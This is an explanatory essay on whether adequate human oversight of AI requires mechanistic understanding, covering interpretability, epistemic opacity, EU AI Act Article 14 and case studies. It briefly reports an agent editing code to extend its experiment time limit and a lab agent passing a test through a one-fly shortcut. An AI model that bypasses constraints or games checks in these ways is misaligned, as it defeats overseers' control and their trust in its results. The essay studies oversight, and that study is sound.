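# How Much Mechanistic Understanding Oversight of AI Systems Requires

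## Can people oversee an AI system they do not understand?

Oversight of an AI system means monitoring it, judging what it does and, where needed, correcting or stopping it. The person or body responsible for this may be the operator who runs the system, the developer who trained it, an outside auditor or a regulator. Many AI systems today are large neural networks, which acquire their abilities through training on data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nobody, including the developer, can trace in detail how such a network gets from a question to an answer. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that oversight without this kind of understanding hardly counts as oversight. Others think that a good test record, a result that people can check, or a rough account of how the system works may be enough for adequate oversight.

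### What a neural network is, and what its developers know about it

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers, done in stages called layers. Each layer contains many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, which is a number fixed by training. It then adds up the results and passes on the total after a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Suppose a neuron receives 2 and 1, and its weights are 0.5 and −3. The total is 1 − 3 = −2, so it passes on 0. If it had received 2 and 0, it would have passed on 1. The numbers that neurons pass on are called activations, and they change with the network's input.

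Language models such as Claude and ChatGPT use a design called the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how it works. A transformer splits a text into short pieces, called tokens, and keeps a list of numbers for each. Every layer adds to these lists in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a block of neurons works on each token separately. After the last layer, each list is the sum of its starting values and everything the layers have added, and the model uses it to predict the next token.

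The weights come from training. Developers run the network on examples and use a formula called a loss function to measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. The training program adjusts the weights accordingly and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. This procedure is well understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a paper on AI in mathematics, points out that students in a first machine-learning class often have to write their own version of backpropagation. It is harder to know what the network has learned, because developers, as Barez and colleagues put it, "specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

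People can train a network to do a task well without knowing how it does it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the kind of sum people do on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned to do this well with a method that relied on the Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Nobody had chosen that method, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

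In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts AI systems with ordinary software. A delivery app lets a customer leave a tip because a programmer added that feature. Amodei quotes the researcher Chris Olah, who says AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

A developer has every weight of a neural network, can record every activation, and could in principle write out the whole network as one huge formula. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) calls neural networks "fully transparent" in this mathematical sense. But the formula is largely "semantically unintelligible", meaning that someone reading it still cannot explain, in terms of the network's subject matter, how its parts interact to produce the output.

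### Evidence from outside and evidence from inside

Behavioural evaluation tests a system by its outputs alone. Testers may use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a way to score them, or try to provoke the model into bad behaviour, which is called red-teaming. This is quick and cheap, and does not require access to the weights. Barez and colleagues call it essential in practice, even though their survey is about examining a model's internals.

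A test covers a finite number of inputs. Whether good results on those inputs carry over to new ones depends on how the model got its answers, which cannot be determined from the answers alone. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. On a test set full of such photos, one of these models could score as well as a model that had learned what fish look like. A picture of a fish in open water might separate the two, but only if the testers think to include one. The problem is worse for claims that a system lacks some property, such as a dangerous ability or a hidden objective. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find one may only mean that the testers did not ask in the right way.

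Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a trained network produce a behaviour and how those parts work together. Sharkey and colleagues compare it to reverse engineering an engine. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. They usually do this by interfering with the part, for example by strengthening it or switching it off, and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

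Four terms from this research recur in any discussion of oversight:

- A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that corresponds to some concept, and that shifts the model's behaviour accordingly when researchers strengthen or suppress it. Anthropic once amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one of its models, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.
- A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to find features. It rewrites a list of activations h as h ≈ Dz, where D is a large dictionary of candidate features and z records how much of each is present, with almost every entry of z at zero.
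- A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations, such as a word's part of speech. Its success shows that the information is there. It does not show that the model uses it.
- A circuit is a set of connected features or other components that together produce a behaviour.

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts, which makes them poor units of explanation. Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would make these features a small part of the total. His essay also describes a circuit that is active when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas"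 and "capital" together activate "Austin". The circuit is evidence that the model reached the answer by way of Texas rather than by recalling a memorised answer to that exact question.

Behavioural and mechanistic evidence complement each other, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the usual contrast between them is misleading. Careful behavioural tests, especially of odd cases where a system breaks down, help researchers guess what algorithm it uses. A claim about an internal part means little until someone has shown what that part contributes to the system's behaviour. The contrast is still useful for an overseer, because an outside auditor may have access only to outputs.

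### The opacity argument

The worry that people cannot oversee what they cannot understand can be put as a short argument:

1. Adequate oversight of a process requires knowing all the relevant elements of that process.
2. Large neural networks are essentially opaque to humans, meaning that no human can know all the relevant elements of how they produce their outputs.
3. So adequate human oversight of large neural networks is impossible.

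Premise 1 is appealing because someone who does not know why a system acts as it does will have trouble telling when it is about to act badly. Amodei says that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, and struggle to rule it out, because they do not understand their models' internal mechanisms. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, hold that safety requires an understanding of how a trained system functions as a whole, which piecemeal explanations do not provide. Amodei's argument supports the need to understand systems much better, and Kästner and Crook's the need to understand them as a whole, but neither text claims, as premise 1 does, that overseers need to know every relevant element.

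The term "essentially opaque" in premise 2 comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to people who do not know every element of it that matters for justifying its result, and essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible to know every such element. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run through more steps than a person can follow. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that the problem extends to deep neural networks. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) adds a time limit to the definition, so that opacity depends on whether the responsible person can survey the steps in time to make a decision. That version suits oversight well, because overseers need an explanation early enough to prevent an accident.

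One reason to think that neural networks are opaque in this strong sense is their size. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that even people with the right training cannot in practice examine every weight and connection of a large model. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses a more troubling possibility, suggested by Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado, that some internal representations match no familiar human concept and may be permanently unknowable. If so, more time and staff would not help people understand them.

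The argument is valid as long as "relevant" means the same thing in both premises. If it covers every weight and activation, premise 2 looks very plausible, but it is less clear why an overseer would need to know all of that. If it covers only what an overseer needs to know to do the job, premise 1 is close to true by definition, and whether humans can know that much is an open question.

### Possible answers to the argument

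People who accept the conclusion would have to keep large neural networks out of any work that demands adequate oversight, or use them there and admit that the oversight is inadequate. Something like the first policy already exists in places. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions, so they cannot legally use a model whose workings nobody understands.

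One can reject the conclusion by denying premise 1 and arguing that overseers do not need to know the process. One version of this objection, which philosophers call computational reliabilism, holds that a long record of correct results under varied conditions justifies relying on a system, whatever goes on inside it. The other version holds that the overseer can check the product instead. If a program reports that two large numbers multiply to give a third, anyone can verify this by multiplying them, without knowing how the program found them.

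Another reply accepts premise 1 but takes "relevant" to require only a coarse-grained explanation, one that describes larger parts and leaves out lower-level detail. This reply can draw on Williams and colleagues, who argue that mechanisms are nested inside one another. A neuroscientist may treat the firing of a brain cell as a simple event or explain it through the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither description is more truly the real mechanism, and which level matters depends on the inquirer's purpose. On this view, an overseer who knows that a model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but knows nothing about the weights involved, might know all the elements relevant to the overseer's purpose.

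The remaining option is to deny premise 2 by arguing that interpretability research can remove the opacity. Amodei, the best-known optimist, hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models, and bets strongly that the field will get there within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Barez and colleagues list serious shortcomings of present methods: explanations are often incomplete, the work scales poorly to large models, and finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. But they call these open challenges and "not fundamental barriers". Researchers dispute whether anyone will ever fully reverse engineer a large model.

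These answers can overlap, because Amodei's hope could come true even if premise 2, read strictly, is also true. A hospital MRI finds a tumour without showing every cell, and a scan that caught most of a model's problems would likewise fall well short of revealing every element of its computation. Sharkey and colleagues also adopt a practical definition, on which understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Understanding of this kind comes in degrees, whereas the opacity argument requires it to be complete.

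### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

When an AI system answers one question at a time, a person can at least read each answer. But AI models now also work as agents, which plan and carry out long, multi-step tasks using software tools. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents working with growing autonomy while developers still cannot guarantee that the agents will behave as intended. The institute concludes that this makes oversight more important.

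METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks that agents can manage by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, at which an agent is likely to succeed at a given rate, such as half the time. It does not measure how long an agent runs on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours. METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth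 of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. They remain weaker than people at work that calls for judgment. Agents' speed adds to the difficulty of oversight, because an agent can produce a week's worth of work faster than a person could, and someone then has to review it.

Much of that work goes into building AI. Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). It also led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February, according to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Led" means that the model could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000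 agents were doing research and engineering at the company that month. Anthropic acknowledged that models that speed up their own development could become harder for people to understand or control.

Nobody can follow that many agents, so developers typically use one AI model to monitor another, as AISI explains. The monitor reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning them. The people in charge then depend on a monitor that is itself a large neural network, and premise 2 applies to it as much as to the agent.

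## What an overseer has to be able to do

According to Premise 1 of the opacity argument, adequate oversight requires knowing all the relevant elements of a process. Which elements are relevant depends on what the overseer is trying to do. A worker who has to stop a factory robot before it hits someone needs to know much less about it than an investigator who has to find out why it swung the wrong way. An overseer of an AI system may have to do five things: decide whether to deploy it, notice faults while it is running, predict how it will behave in new conditions, intervene effectively, and find the cause of a failure.

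### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, two terms that people often use interchangeably. They use "control" for the operational work that engineers or operators do, before or while a system runs, to prevent failures. Oversight is either review after the event or management and policy, and its purpose is to detect failures, correct them and give people reasons to prevent the next one. For example, an engine's fuel injection pump works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control it by fixing its limits in advance. An official who hears appeals against automated decisions exercises oversight without operating the system.

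Oversight that is meant to prevent harm also needs control. If red-teamers find a dangerous flaw before release, someone still needs a way to fix it. The line between oversight and control also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a human inspector who rejects faulty items from an automated production line. One can describe the inspector as overseeing the line from outside, or as the part of a larger system that controls what leaves the factory. If oversight is defined broadly to include correcting and stopping a system, it includes much of what they call control.

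Opacity affects setting limits in advance and reviewing past decisions differently because the two require different knowledge. Engineers who rely on preset limits need a precise description of the system and the situations in which it will operate. Someone reviewing a past decision can often do useful work with just the case file and the outcome.

### What makes oversight effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. On their account, overseers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

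- Causal power: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button gives a factory worker this power over a robot, unless the button is broken. For a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions staff can disregard the ranking.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about their situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
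- Self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars may lose this through boredom, because so little happens that nobody could keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risks. A racist in charge of the admissions program could overrule it whenever it ranked people of colour highly.

Sterz and colleagues say that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If so, an overseer who knows too little is not to blame for failing to prevent an accident. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, found that people's own impressions are consistent with this. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws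 on workshops about designing oversight tools, extends the four conditions to the overseer's working life, arguing that people with a motivating job are more likely to have the right intentions.

Sterz and colleagues write that overseers with epistemic access may still be unsure or even ignorant about some aspects of their situation, as long as they know enough to achieve their aims. That contradicts premise 1 if "relevant" covers every element of the computation. But they deliberately leave open how much knowledge is enough, because it varies by context, and a defender of premise 1 could reply that overseers of a large neural network need to know everything about it. Testing that reply requires looking at what particular overseers need to know.

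### What the EU's AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, consolidated text of July 2026). These systems include those used for remote biometric identification. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

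The company that provides the system must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, interpret that output correctly, decide not to use it or to override it, and stop the system in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

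The Commission's 2021 proposal for the law set a stricter duty to understand. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), a guide to the proposal, quotes the draft as requiring overseers to be able to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system. In the final version, they must "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". The draft also required them to catch signs of malfunction "as soon as possible", a phrase the final version omits.

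Even the draft was about what a system can and cannot do, although "fully understand" sounds like premise 1. A driver can know how a car handles on ice without knowing how its brakes work. The *Translational model* interprets the clause similarly, as saying that engineers should be able to describe the system's abilities and limitations accurately. The draft's requirement would still have been very hard to meet, because to know all the limitations of a language model, an overseer would have to know how it responds to kinds of input that nobody has tried. The word "relevant" narrows the duty to limitations that matter for the use in question, although regulators may still want assurances about these that no test can give.

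The law qualifies the duty to "correctly interpret" outputs by taking into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Suppose a hiring program gives an applicant a score of 80. To interpret it correctly, a recruiter has to know whether it means an 80% chance of doing well in the job or a better score than 80% of applicants. Knowing which parts of the application produced the score would help, but the text does not explicitly require every overseer to be able to find this out.

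Sterz and colleagues think that the Act's requirements on understanding match their condition of epistemic access, and that these requirements don't necessarily cover every detail of a system. They criticize how Article 14 is drafted, because it lists a concrete device, the stop button, alongside a vague duty to understand limitations, and singles out one psychological bias among many. It also doesn't mention a system's inputs, which an overseer may need to understand as much as its outputs.

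No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it without changing its wording. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of what people use them for, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The delay was partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, still listed the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight as under development. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly,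 but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Deciding whether to deploy a system

Before deploying a system, an overseer needs to know how often it succeeds at the kind of work it will be given, how much harm its errors could do, and whether the tests measured the right thing. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh (published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026), shows how easy it is to go wrong on the last point. They did fieldwork in a computational biology lab whose staff test whether AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary lab tasks by methods that scientists would accept. The team writes repeatable tasks, runs the agents on them under set conditions, and then examines the outputs and logs.

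One task used data from videos of fruit flies filmed while a small light went on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average these figures across the group. Its results fell within the permitted margin, so it passed. When the team checked its method, they found that it had used a single fly with plenty of data to represent all the others. This fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average.

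For example, if three flies move at 10, 12 and 14 millimetres per second, an agent that looks only at the middle fly will report the correct average, 12. If the fastest fly moves at 20 instead, the agent will still report 12, although the true average is 14.

To discover the shortcut, the researchers needed only a record of the agent's steps and the knowledge that their field requires calculating an average for each fly first. They did not have to look inside the neural network. More test data might also have exposed the shortcut, if the chosen fly was unusual in some of the new groups. The decision to deploy this agent therefore depended on knowing something about its procedure, but only at the level one biologist would use to explain an analysis to another.

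### Noticing faults in operation

To notice a fault, an overseer has to know what normal operation looks like and which signs would reveal a problem. Ryo, the lead researcher on the biology project, showed Passi and Singh a quick check of this kind. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo plots the positions of the left and right front legs over about two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. Anyone who knows how flies walk can use this check, whatever software produced the data.

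Some errors are not obvious from a plot of the results. The programming language Python numbers the frames of a video from 0, while MATLAB, another language, numbers them from 1. An agent that moves data between the two without allowing for this will shift every label by one frame. The code will run without errors, and the lines on the plot will still alternate. To catch the mistake, an overseer has to know about this difference or compare some labels with the video frame by frame.

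Passi and Singh conclude that agent developers should aim for "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning that they should show users the few signs that would let them recognise a failure in time to act. Their evidence is a set of detailed cases, mostly from one lab, and does not establish how often such failures happen or how many of them better displays would catch. It does show that a person can detect some serious faults with a very small amount of the right information.

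Knowledge does not help an overseer who has stopped paying attention. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system works well for a long time, it is rational for people to turn to other tasks, and they may slip into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". People who see a system's verdict before they have studied a case also tend to notice evidence that supports it, and one remedy is to have them reach their own judgment first.

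Software developers face the same difficulty with agents that write code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use such agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the result. But they found agent-written code hard to review, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, a standard the fruit-fly agent would have met.

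### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

To predict how a system will behave, an overseer needs to know which changes in its circumstances will affect its behavior. The biology team argued about one of these, the wording of the instructions. A minimal prompt gave the agent only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task. The agent's success would then be weak evidence of how it would do for a scientist who gave it less help.

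The team asked separately whether an agent succeeds when the same task is phrased differently and whether it succeeds repeatedly when nothing changes. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt. An overseer needs some reason to expect this pattern to continue for wordings the team has not tried.

Knowing how the system works can supply one. Once the biologists knew that the agent was using one fly to represent the group, they could predict that it would fail whenever that fly was unusual, before seeing any wrong answers. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that control depends on a known system and enough feedback from it. If the context changes or nothing restricts what the system may do, they say, engineers cannot design controls that limit its failures. Premise 1 is more plausible for prediction than for noticing faults, because an overseer cannot know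 in advance which detail of a system's workings will matter in conditions nobody has tried. But in the fruit-fly case, one fact about the agent's method was enough for a useful prediction.

### Intervening effectively

To intervene, an overseer has to know when to act, what the options are and what each would do. Sometimes this requires very little knowledge. A worker who sees a factory robot about to injure a colleague can hit the stop button without understanding the software that moves the arm. With an AI agent, it may be harder to tell that something is wrong, and Passi and Singh write that a pause button does not help users who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

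The overseer also has to know whether a restriction will hold. In 2024, Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a system for automating research, and its testers put a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Passi and Singh use the case to show how an agent can bypass a user's constraints. To prevent this, the testers had to know that the system could change the code containing the limit. They could find that out by checking its permissions, without knowing anything about the neural network.

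Repairing a system usually takes more knowledge than stopping it. D. S. Battistoli, commenting on Schliesser's essay about opacity, recalls Amazon's attempt to use AI to identify promising job applicants. The company had tended to hire and promote men, and the system learned to count terms referring to womanhood against applicants. According to Battistoli, Amazon had a good idea of what in the data was causing this and retrained the system repeatedly, but could not get rid of the problem. Amazon did know enough to protect applicants, which it finally did by dropping the program.

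Passi and Singh found that builders of agents concentrate on ways for users to intervene, such as approval prompts, and neglect what users would need to intervene well. Adding an approval button is easier than explaining clearly what the agent has been doing. They warn that users then become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they were in no position to prevent. They want builders to let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, and employers to give overseers the time, training and authority to act on what they find.

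### Finding the cause after a failure

After an accident, investigators need to know what happened and which circumstances caused it. Schliesser argues that language models make it harder to learn from accidents. Engineers often reverse engineer disasters, working backwards from the visible damage to the part that failed. If a language model was involved, they may be able to show that its output contributed to the accident. But they may never be sure which instructions or internal states led to that output, in which case they cannot be sure what to change.

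Schliesser compares this with the investigation of plane crashes. Aircraft carry black boxes, which record readings from the plane's monitoring devices so that investigators can reconstruct what went wrong. These recordings are often not enough, and investigators also have to reassemble the wreckage in a hangar. Schliesser says that no such recorder exists for language models and wonders whether one is possible at a reasonable cost.

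His teacher George Smith, a philosopher who also worked as a specialist in turbine failures, observed that investigators do not always need to identify the cause of a crash. Being unable to rule out a factor can be reason enough to guard against it in future. This counts against premise 1, because it means people can make aircraft safer while some relevant facts remain unknown. This approach works best when there are few possible causes. After a language model fails, there may be so many that the only way to guard against them all is to stop using the model.

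Another commenter, SusanC, replied to Schliesser that testing can partly make up for a model's opacity. Developers can test a model on questions that were not in its training data and whose answers they know. If it does something strange, they can write related questions to investigate. SusanC also recommends reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. In one example, a model meant to screen out unsuitable text had approved stories about characters who were attracted to each other. Its chain of thought showed that it had understood the stories but had been told to look only for explicit sex, so the fault was in the instructions and was easy to fix.

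Written reasoning is less dependable than a flight recorder because, as Passi and Singh point out, it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. SusanC's explanation is best treated as a hypothesis, which the developer can test by changing the instructions and rerunning the model on the same stories. This gives investigators of AI failures an advantage over aviation investigators, who cannot rerun an accident. The advantage is smaller with agents, because the files and websites they used may have changed.

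Agents leave long records of their actions, but people may struggle to use them. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents, was asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. A person could read it in about half an hour and still not learn why an agent chose a particular tool or changed its approach halfway through.

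Battistoli doubts that investigators will ever be able to fully explain such cases. A ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy made a decision, but Battistoli argues that, as far as anyone knows, no auditor could map how a language model produced its outputs, however long the audit took. Schliesser is sympathetic, but does not want to rule out future developments that make a model's internal steps easier to audit. Interpretability researchers have already traced a few of these steps, such as a model inferring Texas from Dallas and then Austin as the state capital, so the pessimistic view is too strong as a claim about every output. But those researchers could choose an example that suited their methods, while accident investigators have to explain whatever went wrong.

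## Epistemic opacity: what it is and when it is essential

Under Premise 2 of the opacity argument, large neural networks are essentially opaque to humans. Paul Humphreys defined the term "essentially opaque" for computer simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* defines a simulation, in the narrowest sense, as a program that approximates a mathematical model's behavior step by step. A climate simulation may cover 400 years in half-hour steps, or about seven million steps, each with many calculations. The scientists who built it know the equations it solves, but they could never follow the whole calculation.

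### Humphreys's two definitions

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) was a reply to two critics who thought that simulations raised few new philosophical problems. Humphreys argued that philosophers had nearly always treated knowledge as something that humans produce, possess and check, but that in more and more fields computers now do part of this better than people can. This raises the question of how humans can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities, which he called the "anthropocentric predicament." He set aside fully automated science and wrote about what he called the hybrid scenario, in which machines do some of the work and people have to deal with the results. Oversight of AI also belongs to this scenario, because people have to answer for what the system does.

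He gave two definitions:

- **Epistemic opacity.** A process is opaque to an agent X at a given moment if and only if X does not, at that moment, know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process".
- **Essential epistemic opacity.** A process is essentially opaque to X just in case knowing all of those elements is "impossible, given the nature of X".

Opacity of the first kind can be temporary. Long division is opaque to a child who has not learned it but may be transparent to the same child a year later. The definition of essential opacity does not include a time, because essential opacity depends on what X is capable of knowing, not on what X has learned so far.

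Because both definitions say "all", a single unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. A process can also be essentially opaque even if X could get to know any element X chose to look at. Humphreys's claim about simulations is of this kind, because people can check any one addition but there are too many for anyone to check them all.

Humphreys used "impossible" to mean impossible in practice. He gave little weight to arguments about what someone could do in principle, and pointed out that a weather model is useless for prediction if it takes a million years to run. He also accepted that essential opacity might not be permanent. If mathematicians found a formula that solved a simulation's equations exactly, he wrote, the opacity of the link between the model and its application would disappear. So a process may be essentially opaque even if people could reach the same result by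 another process they can follow.

Humphreys said less about which elements are "epistemically relevant". In a footnote he wrote that this depends on the kind of process. He also observed that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

### Opacity as a justification that nobody can check

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) made the definitions more precise by treating a computation as an argument. The premises are the model and the starting data, the conclusion is the output, and the relevant elements are the steps in between. Under this version, a process is opaque to people who lack access to all the steps of the argument and cannot survey them.

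Access and surveying can fail separately. A computer may overwrite its intermediate results so quickly that nobody sees them, which is a failure of access. If it printed them all, people would have access but might still be unable to check so many. Durán and Formanek took the idea of surveying from a debate about mathematical proofs, where a proof is surveyable if mathematicians can check it by hand.

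What counts as one step depends on who is checking. Durán and Formanek give the example of a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who knows how it works can accept its result without tracing the circuit again. A person who understood all of a computer's hardware in this way could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but would run out of time on a much longer program, even if none of its steps were harder.

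They also considered what "impossible" could mean:

- If it means logically contradictory, hardly anything is essentially opaque, because there is no contradiction in the idea of a person checking a trillion sums.
- If it means contrary to human essence, someone has to say what that essence is, and philosophers have disagreed about essences since Aristotle.
- If it means contrary to the laws of physics, one has to choose a physical theory.

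Durán and Formanek settled on a common-sense definition, under which a process is essentially opaque if people cannot justify its steps with the finite time, space and mental capacity they have. A million years is also finite, so the definition only works if the limit is something like a human working life. They allow for this by saying that the exact amount depends on the agent.

They concluded that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans. A sceptic could then say that nobody is justified in believing the results. Durán and Formanek answer that people can be justified if the process is reliable, a view Durán later extended to deep neural networks. According to a 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber, physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers to explore a problem, even though the simulations were inscrutable in practice.

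### Beisbart's dilemma

Beisbart (2021) objects in *Opacity thought through* that Humphreys never said how large an "element" is. One can describe a simulation as a single computation that solves some equations, or divide it into calculations of each position and velocity at each moment, calls to built-in functions, or single additions.

The simulation fails to count as opaque under Humphreys's definition whether its elements are large or small, even though he wrote the definition to capture its opacity. Large elements, such as the state of the simulated atmosphere on a given day, do seem relevant, but there are fairly few of them and scientists can see how they turned out. If the elements are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Scientists use many instruments without knowing every detail of how they work, and Humphreys himself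 thought that leaving out detail can improve understanding.

One might reply that relevance depends on what the person wants to know. Beisbart thinks this makes opacity arbitrary, because no process would be opaque to someone who did not care about its details. The reply works better for oversight than for science in general, because the overseer's job determines what is relevant, rather than the overseer's curiosity.

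Beisbart grants that Durán and Formanek escape the dilemma. If an element is relevant whenever someone would have to check it to show that the whole computation is correct, then every addition the computer performs is relevant, since an error in one could make the result wrong. But he thinks their version captures only part of what people mean by opacity. Scientists have long known that they cannot check a simulation by hand, so they test the program on problems with known solutions, which is called verification.

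His main counterexample is an imaginary "super-scientist" called Susan, who knows every calculation in a simulation and has checked them all. Nothing is opaque to her on Durán and Formanek's definition. Suppose a variable v is greater than 1 at some step. Susan knows this and the values of all the variables one step earlier, but she may not know which of those values made v exceed 1, or what would have happened if one of them had been different. She can therefore know all the facts about the computation without understanding why it came out as it did.

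### Opacity as a matter of difficulty

Beisbart therefore defines a use of a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. He has in mind scientists who have built the simulation, know its equations and have just run it for the first time. They may understand it better after a lot of work. He avoids defining opacity as the impossibility of understanding because nobody could then overcome it.

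Knowing why something happened is easier than understanding why. Beisbart illustrates this with HadCM3, a British climate model that predicted a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Explaining this figure in terms of the computer's circuits or its individual calculations would be hopelessly complicated. But scientists know why the model produced it, because they can explain it in terms of the climate. The model started from certain conditions and contained certain equations for the ocean and atmosphere, and the program solved those equations well enough.

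On an account that Beisbart takes from the philosopher Alison Hills, scientists must also be able to reason about similar cases to understand why the simulation gives its result. For example, they would have to work out how far the sea would rise if they changed the way the model represents clouds, or what they would have to change to get 0.32 metres instead. Scientists cannot easily do this, and Beisbart concludes that the simulation is opaque.

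Scientists could change the model and run it again, as climate scientists often do. Beisbart replies that this takes a lot of computing time. He cites a test in which a single processor took about four hours to simulate one month with a low-resolution version of HadCM3. At that rate, simulating 1990 to 2100 would take about 220 days. Repeated runs can give scientists a feel for the model, such as that more of one thing leads to more of another, but they often need exact figures. They would also need to know what would happen if the hardware or the program went wrong.

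### Testing the definitions on a language model

Suppose a language model has 100 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so producing a token takes roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations. A person who checked one operation per second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,300 years to check one token and more than three million years to check an answer of 500 tokens.

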